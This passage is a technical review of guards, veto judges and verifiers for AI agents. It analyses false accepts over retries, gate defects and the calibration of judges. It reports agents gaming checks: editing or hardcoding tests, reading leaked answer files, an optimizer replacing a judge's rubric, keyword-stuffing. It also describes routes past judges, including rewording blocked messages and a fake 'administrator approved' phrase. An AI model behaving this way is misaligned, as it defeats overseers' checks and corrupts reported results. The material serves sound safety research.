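Guards can improve task success more when agents often attempt forbidden actions, the tools allow those actions, and the actions spoil the result. The airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More* meet all three conditions. In τ²-bench's retail domain, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, and guards on eight retail tasks lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%, mainly because of a bug in one guard. On BFCL, another benchmark, a guard that checked whether each called tool existed rejected nothing in 200 tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the gain, which was 30 points instead of 12 on eight airline tasks chosen because they often led to violations.

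How well a check works depends on the type of rule. Nguyen's VerAct uses symbolic code to check rules such as medication limits and spending thresholds. Over 28,080 runs with four language models, it completed 80.1% of tasks with no violations, compared with 15.4% for guardrails based on generated code. Performance fell by 41% when language models verified their own actions, mostly because they confused the order or timing of events or got the arithmetic wrong. The rules tested were like R1 and suit code well, so the results don't show how well symbolic checks would work for a rule like R3.

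Telling the agent why a call was blocked also seems to help it complete tasks, though perhaps not by much. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested this on τ²-bench with a guard whose rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when rejections came with an explanation, and 68.9% when they did not. Only the drop without explanations was statistically significant. The effect of the guard with explanations varied between models, from a gain of 4.4 points for a very small Qwen model to a loss of 6.5 for a larger one. At least 33 forbidden calls changed the database in runs without the guard, while none of the calls the guard blocked took effect.

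The main results are below. "Safe" means that the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

| Study | Agents and tasks | Baseline | With the check | What can block | Help after a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% success, 0% safe | 23.3% success, 0% safe | Veto judge, for up to three attempts | The judge's reason |
| *Reason Less, Verify More* | GPT-4o-mini, airline | 29.6% success | 42.0% success | Guard | The guard's reason |
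| *Reason Less, Verify More* | GPT-5.2, airline | 61.2% success | 71.6% success | Guard | The guard's reason |
| *LEANGUARD* | Several models, τ²-bench | 72.7% success | 70.9% success | Guard | The guard's feedback |
| Nguyen | Four models, 28,080 runs | 15.4% success with generated-code guardrails | 80.1% success, no violations | Symbolic verifier | Not compared |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% safe | 88.0% safe | Guard | The guard's reason and the remaining plan |
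| Im | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, airline and retail | 11.1% of runs had a forbidden change | No significant reduction | Veto judge | The judge's objection |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four models, office tasks | Safety score 64–77 | Safety score 72–85; completion changed by −8.4 to +0.1 points | Veto based on a model's prediction | The prediction |
| Althoubi | Shell commands, no running agent | 10.0% false rejects | 7.0% when the check could abstain | Guard | Not tested |

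None of these designs combines a deterministic guard with a separate advisory judge. Soteria comes closest, but its advice after a block comes from the plan and the guard's message. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, a deterministic verifier gives the model the reasons its plan was unsafe, without a judge. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model suggests how to fix a blocked action, but the same model decides whether to block it. The gains in the table are therefore useful evidence about guards and plans, but they don't show how much an advisory judge would add to a guard that already gives reasons for its rejections.

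## What happens when repeated retries meet an imperfect guard?

An agent that makes only one proposal will probably not find a gap in the guard's rule, such as the second order number a purchase gets after an exchange. Repeated attempts give it a much better chance of finding one.

### How false accepts add up

Suppose the refund agent is handling difficult claims and its attempts are independent. It proposes the right settlement 10% of the time, and the guard always accepts it. The other 90% of its proposals are wrong. The guard accepts 5% of those because of gaps in the rule. The run ends as soon as the guard accepts a proposal.

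With one attempt, the chance of accepting a wrong settlement is 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%. The guard accepts a right one 10% of the time and rejects the proposal in the remaining 85.5% of cases. Every rejection leads to another attempt, with another 4.5% chance of a wrong settlement getting through. If a is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and b the chance that it is wrong and accepted, then within n attempts

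chance of accepting a wrong output = b / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^n).

By this calculation, a guard that stops 95% of wrong proposals would approve a wrong settlement in 17% of runs with up to five attempts and 31% of runs with unlimited attempts.

The fraction of acceptances that are wrong, b / (a + b), is 31% however many attempts the agent gets. More attempts only mean that more runs end in an acceptance. Iyengar (2026) proves the corresponding formula for right outputs in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) applies the same fraction to jobs with several steps, where the agent retries each step until the checks accept it. If a job had three such steps, each with a 31% chance of ending wrong, it would have a 67% chance of containing at least one wrong step.

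Real claims also vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of proposing the correct settlement on each attempt for half of the claims, and no chance for the rest, perhaps because a receipt is missing. The guard still accepts 5% of wrong proposals. With one attempt per claim, 13% of accepted settlements are wrong. With five attempts, 23% are wrong. With no limit, 52% are wrong, because the guard eventually accepts a wrong proposal for every impossible claim. Among settlements accepted on the fifth attempt, 62% are wrong.

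Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in the coding models of the time. They used the small set of tests in the HumanEval benchmark as the guard, and a much larger set to check which accepted programs were correct. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remained they were more likely to produce a wrong program that passed. To find the best number of attempts, the researchers gave 1 point for a correct program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though computation was free, and with a high enough penalty it was best to make no attempts.

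A stronger model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were wrong less often when a stronger model wrote them. Iyengar looked only at the wrong programs and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both results can be true, because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs but its mistakes are more plausible. A marketplace that measured its guard's false-accept rate with one model would therefore have to measure it again after switching models.

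### How a veto judge can make things worse

Now add a veto judge to the first example. It rejects half of the right settlements and none of the wrong ones. This is a bad judge, but Bhardwaj and colleagues' theorem, that a veto judge cannot raise the rate of false accepts, covers bad judges too. The chances that a run ends with a wrong or a right settlement are:

| Attempts allowed | Wrong, guard alone | Right, guard alone | Wrong, with veto judge | Right, with veto judge |
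|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 10% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 17% | 37% | 19% | 21% |
| 10 | 25% | 55% | 30% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 31% | 69% | 47% | 53% |

On a single attempt the theorem holds, and the judge leaves the 4.5% unchanged. When the guard works alone, the run ends once it accepts a correct settlement. If there is also a judge and it rejects that settlement, the agent has to try again and could get a wrong one past the guard. From the second attempt on, the system with the judge approves more wrong settlements than the guard would alone.

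The theorem is still correct because it concerns the share of wrong proposals that get through, which stays at 5%, but the judge increases the number of wrong proposals the agent makes. Bhardwaj and colleagues discuss elsewhere how errors accumulate over retries. If every attempt is wrong and the guard accepts a share α of wrong work, the chance of a false accept within m attempts is 1 − (1 − α)^m, or 23% for five attempts when α is 5%. They point out that published reliability figures usually leave this out, but they don't apply the formula to veto judges there. They also argue that an attacker who controls the judge can only hold up the run, but with retries and an imperfect guard, the attacker can also make the judge reject right outputs until a wrong one gets through.

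A veto judge lowers the eventual share of wrong outputs only if, among the outputs the guard accepts, it rejects a larger fraction of the wrong ones than of the right ones. If the judge rejected 80% of those wrong settlements and half of the right ones, the wrong share under unlimited retries would fall from 31% to 15%. If the guard never accepted a wrong output, the judge's mistakes would only waste attempts. Stroebl and colleagues similarly treat false rejects as a minor problem for proof checkers, because the model can generate more proofs.

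Iyengar shows that real judges can fall on either side of a similar threshold, so taking more verdicts can raise or lower the acceptance of wrong answers. The tests used eight LLM judges and compared a single verdict with the majority of nine. On mathematics problems, taking nine verdicts raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the overall success rate barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges often confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

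### How feedback can lead an agent to a gap

The arithmetic so far assumes that attempts are independent, but feedback is meant to change what the agent does next. An agent that learns it has already refunded $50 on this order might correct the amount, or it might look for an order number with no refunds on it.

Suppose an advisory judge's explanations raise the agent's chance of a right settlement on each attempt from 10% to 20%, but also steer its wrong proposals toward the guard's gaps, so that the guard accepts 20% of them instead of 5%. Then a is 20%, b is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, and under unlimited retries 44% of runs end with a wrong settlement, up from 31%, even though the agent is right twice as often. Advice that simply halved the agent's chance of being right, to 5%, would have a similar effect, raising the wrong share from 31% to 49%. The judge needs no authority over the guard in either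 case.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that α rises from one attempt to the next, because the agent learns from each rejection what the gate blocks, but they don't have enough data to test this. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides some evidence. It alters software tests to contradict the task description, for example by requiring a function to return 3 when the description implies 2. No correct program can pass, so an agent that passes has cheated. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised average success on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

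Newer models still cheat, though not always after repeated failure. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave impossible tasks to three Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120, always by writing code to fit the faulty test. In an exploratory analysis of 55 cheats, 16 came before the agent had run any test, and the number of earlier failed test runs didn't distinguish cheating runs from honest ones. Apparently the agents could often tell what the test required by reading the test file. Knowing the details of a guard may therefore matter more than having many chances to get past it.

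The danger is greater when a language model both gives the feedback and makes the decision. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examines a loop in which a language model answers questions about medical images and a model checks the answers. Over five turns, the checker accepted a wrong answer in 88% of the runs that started with one, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

A check can also be good at deciding which proposals to accept but poor at guiding the next attempt, or the reverse. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), which studies models that edit code for drawing diagrams, recommends measuring a verifier's decisions separately from its guidance. For the guard-and-judge design, this means measuring the guard's false accepts with the judge's feedback switched on, since that feedback determines which wrong proposals reach the guard.

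### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured false accepts in their own gates. Their catalog had 69 tasks, such as balancing accounts and checking contracts, and most had a gate written in ordinary code. They took finished work that a gate had accepted, damaged it in known ways, and ran the gate again. A program with no access to the gates' code did most of the damage. Five AI agents, which saw each task's purpose but not its gate, also made changes that followed a requirement's wording but defeated its purpose.

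The tests exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. Of these defects, 34 caused a gate to accept damaged work, 2 caused it to reject good work, and 11 caused it to report that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work.

Many of these gates were vacuous: they passed when the thing they were checking was absent. One gate for an account ledger required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass the gate by deleting every transaction. The instructions forbade deleting entries, but the gate did not enforce this. The R1 guard has a similar gap. When it looks up the second order number, it finds no earlier refunds, so it calculates their total as $0.

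Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to a list of known law reports and checked each one it found. If an invented citation named a report that wasn't on the list, the search missed it and the document passed. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 defects as vacuity, but that doesn't seem to fit the two gates that rejected good work.

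The usual fix is to require that the material exists before checking its quality. The ledger gate now confirms that all the original transactions are still there.

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged files. But Bhardwaj and colleagues had used the same kinds of damage to find the defects, so this mostly showed that they had fixed the defects those tests could reveal. They then tested the unchanged gates on files damaged in a new way. The earlier program had emptied whole files or replaced their contents with filler, while the new one kept a file's structure and removed its substance, for example by leaving a contract's headings with no text beneath them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files (23.3%, 95% interval 14% to 35%).

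Three of the 14 were in the gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements. The researchers had already fixed the same weakness in a similar gate, which had accepted an operations manual consisting only of headings, but they had not fixed it in these three.

A second kind of defect, which they call self-attestation, arises when the thing under examination supplies the value that the check relies on. They found three examples:

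- Every passing verdict had to include a written reason. The software tested whether the reason was empty by calling a function that the reason itself could redefine, so an empty one could pass.
- A test for an installer used a stand-in for the real operating system, and the stand-in always reported success. Many real systems refuse that kind of installation.
- The permanent log copied the name of the deciding gate from a label that the gate could set to anything.

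Requiring the material to exist doesn't help here, because it already exists. The check has to take the value from a source that the party being checked can't change, just as the guard for R1 should read the amount paid from the payment records. Two AI agents found these defects while auditing the code, so how often they occur has not been measured. The damaged files could not have revealed the defects, because the fault was in the software that used the gates' results.

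### When a better score means worse work

Each time an optimizer rewrites a prompt to raise its score, it makes another attempt against the same fixed check. Wahi lists eleven failures from months of running PROCTOR and its earlier versions. They fall into four groups: biased judges, faults in the scoring software, wrong reference answers, and exploitation of the score.

In the strangest case, an optimizer trying to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings in it, and the scoring software silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings. Because the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, deterministic code, working as written, adopted the ruined prompt, which stayed in place until a person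 noticed.

In another case, agents reviewing contracts could open files containing the expected answers, left over from earlier tests. They scored 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, the same setup scored 68.1%.

An error in one of the 47 test cases revealed the cheating. The expected answer listed a period in a standard introductory sentence as a fatal violation, which no honest review would have reported.

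Wrong reference answers also did lasting damage. A data import fault marked contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. An agent that correctly reported the missing clauses then appeared to be wrong, so the optimizer removed the tax rules from its instructions.

The optimizer also exploited a judge that favored certain keywords in the agent's explanations. It had the agent add a standard opening full of those keywords. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

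PROCTOR's mechanical checks now catch some of these problems, for example by confirming that an edited prompt still produces output in the required format. But six edits got past both these checks and the Teacher, then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. PROCTOR then reversed them.

### Reducing the risk

Wahi now plants impossible cases, called canaries, in the test suites. A perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. The marketplace could plant a claim on an order that nobody had paid for, and if the agent settled it, the guard would have a flaw. But a canary detects cheating only if the agent tries it on the canary. An agent might recognize the planted claim and fail it deliberately, or might use the second order number only on real claims.

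Held-out checks are tests that the agent never sees. *SpecBench* (2026) uses them on 30 programming tasks, the largest being to build an operating-system kernel. All the frontier agents scored near the maximum on the visible tests but did worse on held-out tests that combined the same features, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Held-out tests lose their value once the agent receives their results, because it can then adapt to them too. They also need enough cases; most of Wahi's held-out sets have only four to eight, so a single case can move the score by 12 to 25 points. For refunds, a held-out check would have to run before the payment, and a failure should send the claim to a person instead of starting another attempt.

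Designers can also withhold details of the guard. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored the lost performance, though they could still write code that fitted a particular test. Withholding details also conflicts with the evidence that detailed error messages help agents recover. A reasonable compromise is to explain rejections fully when the rule is exact, as R1 is when its records are accurate, and to give less detail when the rule only approximates what its designers want.

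A smaller retry budget reduces false accepts, but it also reduces successes. In the first example, cutting the limit from ten attempts to five lowers wrong settlements from 25% to 17% of runs and correct settlements from 55% to 37%. When some claims are much harder than others, the cut also makes accepted settlements more reliable, because those accepted late are the most likely to be wrong. The marketplace could instead keep the larger budget and have a person review anything accepted after the third attempt. It could also make the guard stricter as the number of attempts grows. For a model that scored software patches, Iyengar's method chose a lenient passing score when the agent had two attempts and a stricter one when it had four or more. Wahi limits retries to three, partly because a draft accepted on the third attempt may have improved or may only be more to the Teacher's liking.

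Agents also cheat less if they have an acceptable way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Instructions can also help. Ghosh found that Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, but on only 1 when told not to write special cases for the tests and on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. Neither sentence made it worse at ordinary tasks.

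A good judge can catch some of what the guard misses. In Ghosh's tests, a language-model judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, while fixed rules caught only 27 cheats. At those error rates, giving the judge a veto would greatly reduce the share of wrong outputs. But the agents had not tried to disguise their cheating, and they had not retried after seeing the judge's objections. Over repeated attempts, an agent could also find cheats that the judge misses.

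## What if a safety rule depends on meaning?

Designers can close a gap in the guard for R1 once they find it. For example, if an exchange gives a purchase a second order number, the guard can count refunds by purchase instead of by order number. Gaps are harder to close for R3, which forbids sending a customer's medical details to the merchant. Ray's theorem doesn't cover R3, because no known program can reliably tell whether a message reveals anything medical.

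The marketplace has roughly four options. It can restrict the agent until code can check everything it sends. It can have a model pick out the relevant facts and let code apply the rule to them. It can let a judge block messages. Since any such judge will make mistakes, the marketplace can also measure them and decide how many to accept.

### Why a longer word list doesn't solve it

Suppose the agent writes to a merchant, "Please collect the parcel after Thursday, when she is back from St Mary's." The note is harmless if St Mary's is the school where the customer teaches, but it breaks R3 if St Mary's is a hospital. The words are the same in both cases, so a check based only on the note's text must get one of them wrong.

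*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system for approving agents' actions that is built around this problem. Yang calls a threat lexical if a fixed piece of text identifies it, such as a command that deletes every file on a computer, and semantic if a harmless action can look just like it. For example, an engineer fixing a fault and a thief collecting passwords might run the same command to read a stored secret.

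Deterministic rules correctly classified 48% of the actions in a test set of mostly semantic threats. Yang then wrote more rules using separate data, which raised accuracy to 56%. The gain came from threats with recognizable text, such as those involving cloud credentials, where accuracy rose from 40% to 70%. Accuracy stayed at 29% for database actions and 50% for software packages, while a language-model judge scored 86% and 80%.

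The experiment doesn't show that rules must fail, since someone else might have written better ones. But any check that sees only the command must fail here, because the commands are identical. A judge that reads only the St Mary's note likewise can do no better than code. It needs the rest of the conversation, where the customer may have mentioned her operation.

Ray measured how well models use such context, using 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same action and the same instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user, and in the other, unauthorized version it came from text that a tool had returned. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version the higher risk score in 97% of pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 56%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance. Code could use this context too, if the software recorded where each instruction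 came from. It is harder to imagine a similar label for everything in a conversation that might hint at an illness.

### Restricting the agent until code suffices

Many rules don't have this problem. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in three benchmarks. After excluding sentences that weren't really requirements, they judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 rules for a customer-service agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records, or 93 of 126 (74%) in total. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool call's arguments, asking the user to confirm, or sending a fixed message.

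The 74% figure depends on having precise rules. Of the 80 agent-safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no rules, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". A language model wrote most of the medical rules, so hospitals' own rules might have a different mix.

The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, and common sense. One rule bars the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but doesn't define what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a more precise substitute, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this perfectly, but a customer who writes "I think you owe me something for this" would get nothing until she replied with that exact word.

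For R3, the marketplace could stop the agent from writing to merchants in its own words. The agent would instead fill in a form with only an order number, a fault chosen from a list, and a collection date, which leaves nowhere to mention a ward or St Mary's. The guard would check each entry, and fixed code would turn the entries into a message such as "Please collect order 4417 after Thursday."

A person would still have to review the list once, because an entry such as "customer in hospital" would break R3 every time the agent used it. The form also can't cover everything. If a merchant asks how a chair leg broke, the agent can't answer, and the question has to go to a person or a less certain check.

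### Can a model sort the rules?

Hong and colleagues decided by hand which rules code could enforce. A bank whose agent must follow thousands of regulations might prefer to have a model sort them. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can do this.

One rule can require both code and a language-model judge. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. If a model wrongly assigns that decision to code, the check might pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict, without alerting anyone. Assigning the date comparison to the judge would only add an unnecessary call.

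Rhodes had four models label 832 such conditions. Their labels agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with κ between 0.92 and 0.99 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. On conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial rules, κ was between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o labeled 41 of these 231 conditions as checkable by code, and Llama labeled 145.

A company can't solve the problem by picking a cautious model, because a model's caution can vary with the type of rule. GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four on regulations but the least cautious on the rules of a deployed agent, where it chose code for 71% of the conditions that needed judgment. That percentage is rough because only 24 conditions in the set needed judgment and a language model produced the reference labels. A person also sorted 53 of the financial rules, and agreement there was similarly low.

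Using several models and keeping only unanimous answers works better. When all four classified a condition as checkable by code, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% on the agent's rules. Conditions in the agent's rules often contain a field name, such as `customer_consent_logged`, so they look more mechanical than they are.

Rhodes therefore treats a unanimous answer as a nomination and then tests the check. The check must read only fields that the agent can't write, its result must change when those fields change, and its result must stay the same when the record is reworded. A guard for R3 that read a field called `contains_medical_details`, filled in by the agent, would fail the first test. These tests reject most of the wrong nominations, but they also leave fewer rules for code to check.

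An earlier version measured how often the check agreed with a reference judge, but agreement turned out to be uninformative. It ranged from 30% to 77% across the groups of conditions that Rhodes compared, yet the share of conditions that code could really settle did not rise with agreement. The judge missed the same things as the models it was supposed to correct.

### Facts from a model, logic from code

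Some systems give a model only the part of a rule that depends on meaning. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, use the example of a traveler who wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if she flies, the hotel booking must start on the day she arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay from March 15. The system checks the bookings as follows:

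1. A language model breaks the request into small facts to look up, such as the total cost, the arrival date and the first night at the hotel.
2. Code reads whatever it can from the booking records. The model answers narrow questions about the rest.
3. The system writes the traveler's conditions in Dafny, the proof-checking language that Soteria also uses.
4. A solver combines the facts. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel booking starts a day too early, so the trip fails.

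On three benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.5 supplying the facts, this method's classifications matched a majority vote of three frontier models on 64% to 97% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the agent. That was 5 to 31 percentage points better than Opus 4.5 judging the runs directly. The gains were largest on runs in which agents might have invented results. Opus 4.5 was also one of the three voting models, and any mistake that all three made counted as correct.

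Zhou and colleagues credit the improvement to formal logic, but I would expect the narrow questions to account for much of it.

Once the facts are fixed, an ordinary Python program can check just as reliably that $750 is no more than $800. Yet a judge that wrote Python checks scored 15 to 22 points lower on the benchmark of invented results.

The logic adds very little for R3, because the rule depends on a single fact, whether the message reveals anything medical, and the proof only confirms that the model answered no. Narrower questions might still help. Code could ask the model whether the message names an illness, a medicine, an operation, or a stay in a hospital or ward, and block the message if any answer is yes. This would probably catch the note about the ward. But somebody has to think of the questions, and a revealing message that fits none of them would pass with a proof attached.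 Zhou and colleagues say that most of their system's remaining errors come from breaking up the request and extracting the facts.

The formal rule can also be wrong. In *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating planning problems from English into a formal planning language, only 24.8% of GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning when it was given no examples, although 94.4% looked valid. The best specially trained model scored 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues report this range in their survey. The figures are old, and they cover descriptions of three toy domains, such as stacking blocks, not safety rules.

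Newer results vary widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that translates requirements into temporal logic. Its output was well formed 93.7% of the time but had the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. Automatic checks for obvious faults, such as a rule that nothing could satisfy, passed 86.2% of the translations, so at least 58% of the translations passed every check but had the wrong meaning.

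In *LTLGuard* (2026), help with grammar and relevant examples raised the score of a 12-billion-parameter model from 31.4% to 67.1%. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models translated most of its requirements correctly within a few attempts, but repeatedly failed on others. If only one attempt in five is correct, it is useful only if someone can tell which one it is.

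A wrong translation can give false assurance. If the formal version of R3 forbids only the names of illnesses, the checker will report no violation in the note about the ward. When a marketplace has three rules, a person can check each translation once, as He and colleagues did for Soteria. The risk is greater when a model writes new formal rules for every task, because nobody has time to read them all.

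### Giving the judge power to block

If neither a form nor a list of narrow questions is enough, a language-model judge can decide whether each message goes out. On Yang's test set, the original rules were right 48.1% of the time. Four judges from two providers were right 83.6% to 85.2% of the time, which still left roughly one action in six wrong.

How a system uses its judge also matters. In an earlier version of Yang's system, the judge reviewed every action that the rules hadn't blocked, and false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. The newer version acts on the judge's objection only when the judge is confident. On a separate set of 630 actions, this change cut missed threats from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%.

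Yang's judge can issue a warning or send an action to a person for review, but it can't block the action outright. A warning lets the action go ahead, so only review would help with R3. Yang reports that the system blocked no harmless actions outright in 45,000 replayed actions. That result is much easier to achieve when the judge can't block actions itself, and a harmless message held for review still arrives late.

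Afoud and Wu give their judges more authority. In VReAct, deterministic checks examine the agent's work first, and a judge reads only the work that passes. A controller written in ordinary code enforces every verdict. If the agent uses up its attempts, it stops and reports which check it failed.

Their pilot study provides little evidence in favor of the judges. A small Llama model had to answer questions that required four linked facts. Without any checks it answered none, while with deterministic checks and no judge it succeeded in eight of ten runs. Those ten runs covered only five questions, each asked twice with identical results, and a rule against repeating a search may explain much of the difference. Across the study, deterministic checks led to eight corrections and judges to one.

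One judge rejected all five of the agent's plans on the grounds that they didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do. Its verdict was binding, so the system had to work without a plan each time. This happened to do no harm, because runs without a plan succeeded far more often than runs with one.

The judges in the pilot used the same model as the agent, so they probably had the same weaknesses. In informal runs with larger models, a judge rejected some fluent but unsupported answers that the deterministic checks had accepted. Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge during development, writing a coded check for any mistake it catches repeatedly, and using the judge in operation only for what code can't cover. For R3, the word "ward" could go on a list, but the judge would still have to handle St Mary's.

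Because the judge is imperfect, an agent that is allowed to rewrite a blocked message may eventually find wording that reveals the same information and gets past the judge. Sending blocked messages straight to a person avoids this.

### Choosing an error rate

A judge can give each message a risk score, and the marketplace can block any message that scores at or above a threshold. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages to merchants would reveal something medical. The choice might look like this:

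| Threshold | Revealing messages missed, of 50 | Harmless messages blocked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 (40%) | 19 (2%) |
| Medium | 5 (10%) | 95 (10%) |
| Low | 1 (2%) | 380 (40%) |

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that this trade-off has a limit. For any given miss rate, there is a lowest rate of false blocks that any method can achieve with the same information. Giving the judge more information, such as the conversation with the customer, may improve the trade-off.

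Misses add up over many messages, as false accepts do over retries. Even at a 2% miss rate, if errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 revealing messages gets through.

A second judge may help little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and it may block additional harmless messages. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of revealing messages and wrongly block 10% of harmless ones, and the marketplace blocks a message if either judge objects. Together they will miss between 0% and 10% of revealing messages and wrongly block between 10% and 20% of harmless ones, depending on how much their errors overlap.

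Ray uses conformal calibration to choose a threshold with some guarantee. In the simplest form, the marketplace collects *n* messages known to break R3, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold at the lowest score. If the next revealing message comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores, so the chance that it scores below every example and gets through is at most 1/(*n* + 1). That is 5% with 19 examples and 1% with 99.

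The guarantee doesn't require a good judge. A bad judge gives some revealing messages very low scores, which pushes the threshold down and blocks more harmless messages. In the worst case, the only threshold that meets the target blocks everything.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 attackers' instructions. With a target of missing at most 5% of attacks, every judge had to block everything. But each calibration used only half of the attacks, 17 or 18 examples, and even a threshold set at the lowest of 18 scores guarantees only a miss rate of at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. With so few examples, no judge could have guaranteed the target without blocking everything, so the result reflects the size of the test more than the quality of the judges.

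With a looser target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. With a 20% target, it missed about 14% of attacks, though the true figure could have been as high as 26%. Larger judges weren't reliably better than smaller ones. But all the judges saw short instructions without context, and they might do better with a full conversation.

### When the measured rate no longer applies

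Calibration assumes that future violations will resemble the examples, but an attacker can write ones that don't. Ray added to the attacks a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. A merchant who wanted a customer's health records could similarly tell the agent that she had agreed to share them.

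Ray gives a limit on the damage. Suppose the marketplace calibrates a judge so that a conversation of *H* messages has at most a probability δ of a violation, and an attacker can raise the miss rate on each message by at most η. The probability of a violation is then at most

δ + Hη.

For ten messages, a 5% target and an η of 2 percentage points, the limit rises from 5% to 25%. If the marketplace knew η, it could compensate with a stricter threshold, but only when η is smaller than the risk it allows per message. Here the allowed risk is 0.5% (5% divided by ten) and η is 2 percentage points, so no stricter threshold would restore the 5% guarantee.

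Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Two agents can have identical records when nothing blocks them, but after a block, one gives up on the message while the other reveals the same detail in different words. Ray proves that no analysis of the unblocked records can show which agent the marketplace has.

Ray therefore also tested judges on a running agent, with 949 simulated runs for each setup. A judge with 3 billion parameters cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it did so by blocking 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent completed fewer tasks. A judge with 7 billion parameters blocked only 12% of calls. It cut successful attacks to 3.2%, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

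In a further test of 389 tasks, the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes these 22 as evidence that blocking led the agent into new violations, though some may reflect variation between runs.

### Is a probability good enough?

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that guarantees for a whole agent system should be probabilistic, and that a single check can't provide them. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before it sets off, one layer checks that its plan follows the instructions and the home's rules. A second uses sensor data to check whether conditions allow the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. A third controls the robot's movements, for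 example by limiting the force of its arm.

The layers are separate because the information they need becomes available at different times. No check of the plan in advance could know that somebody would step into the corridor. If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If three layers work correctly with probabilities of 99%, 98% and 99%, the probability that all three do is at least 96%. This holds even if their failures are related, because the worst case is that the failures never coincide, which makes the total probability of failure 1% + 2% + 1% = 4%.

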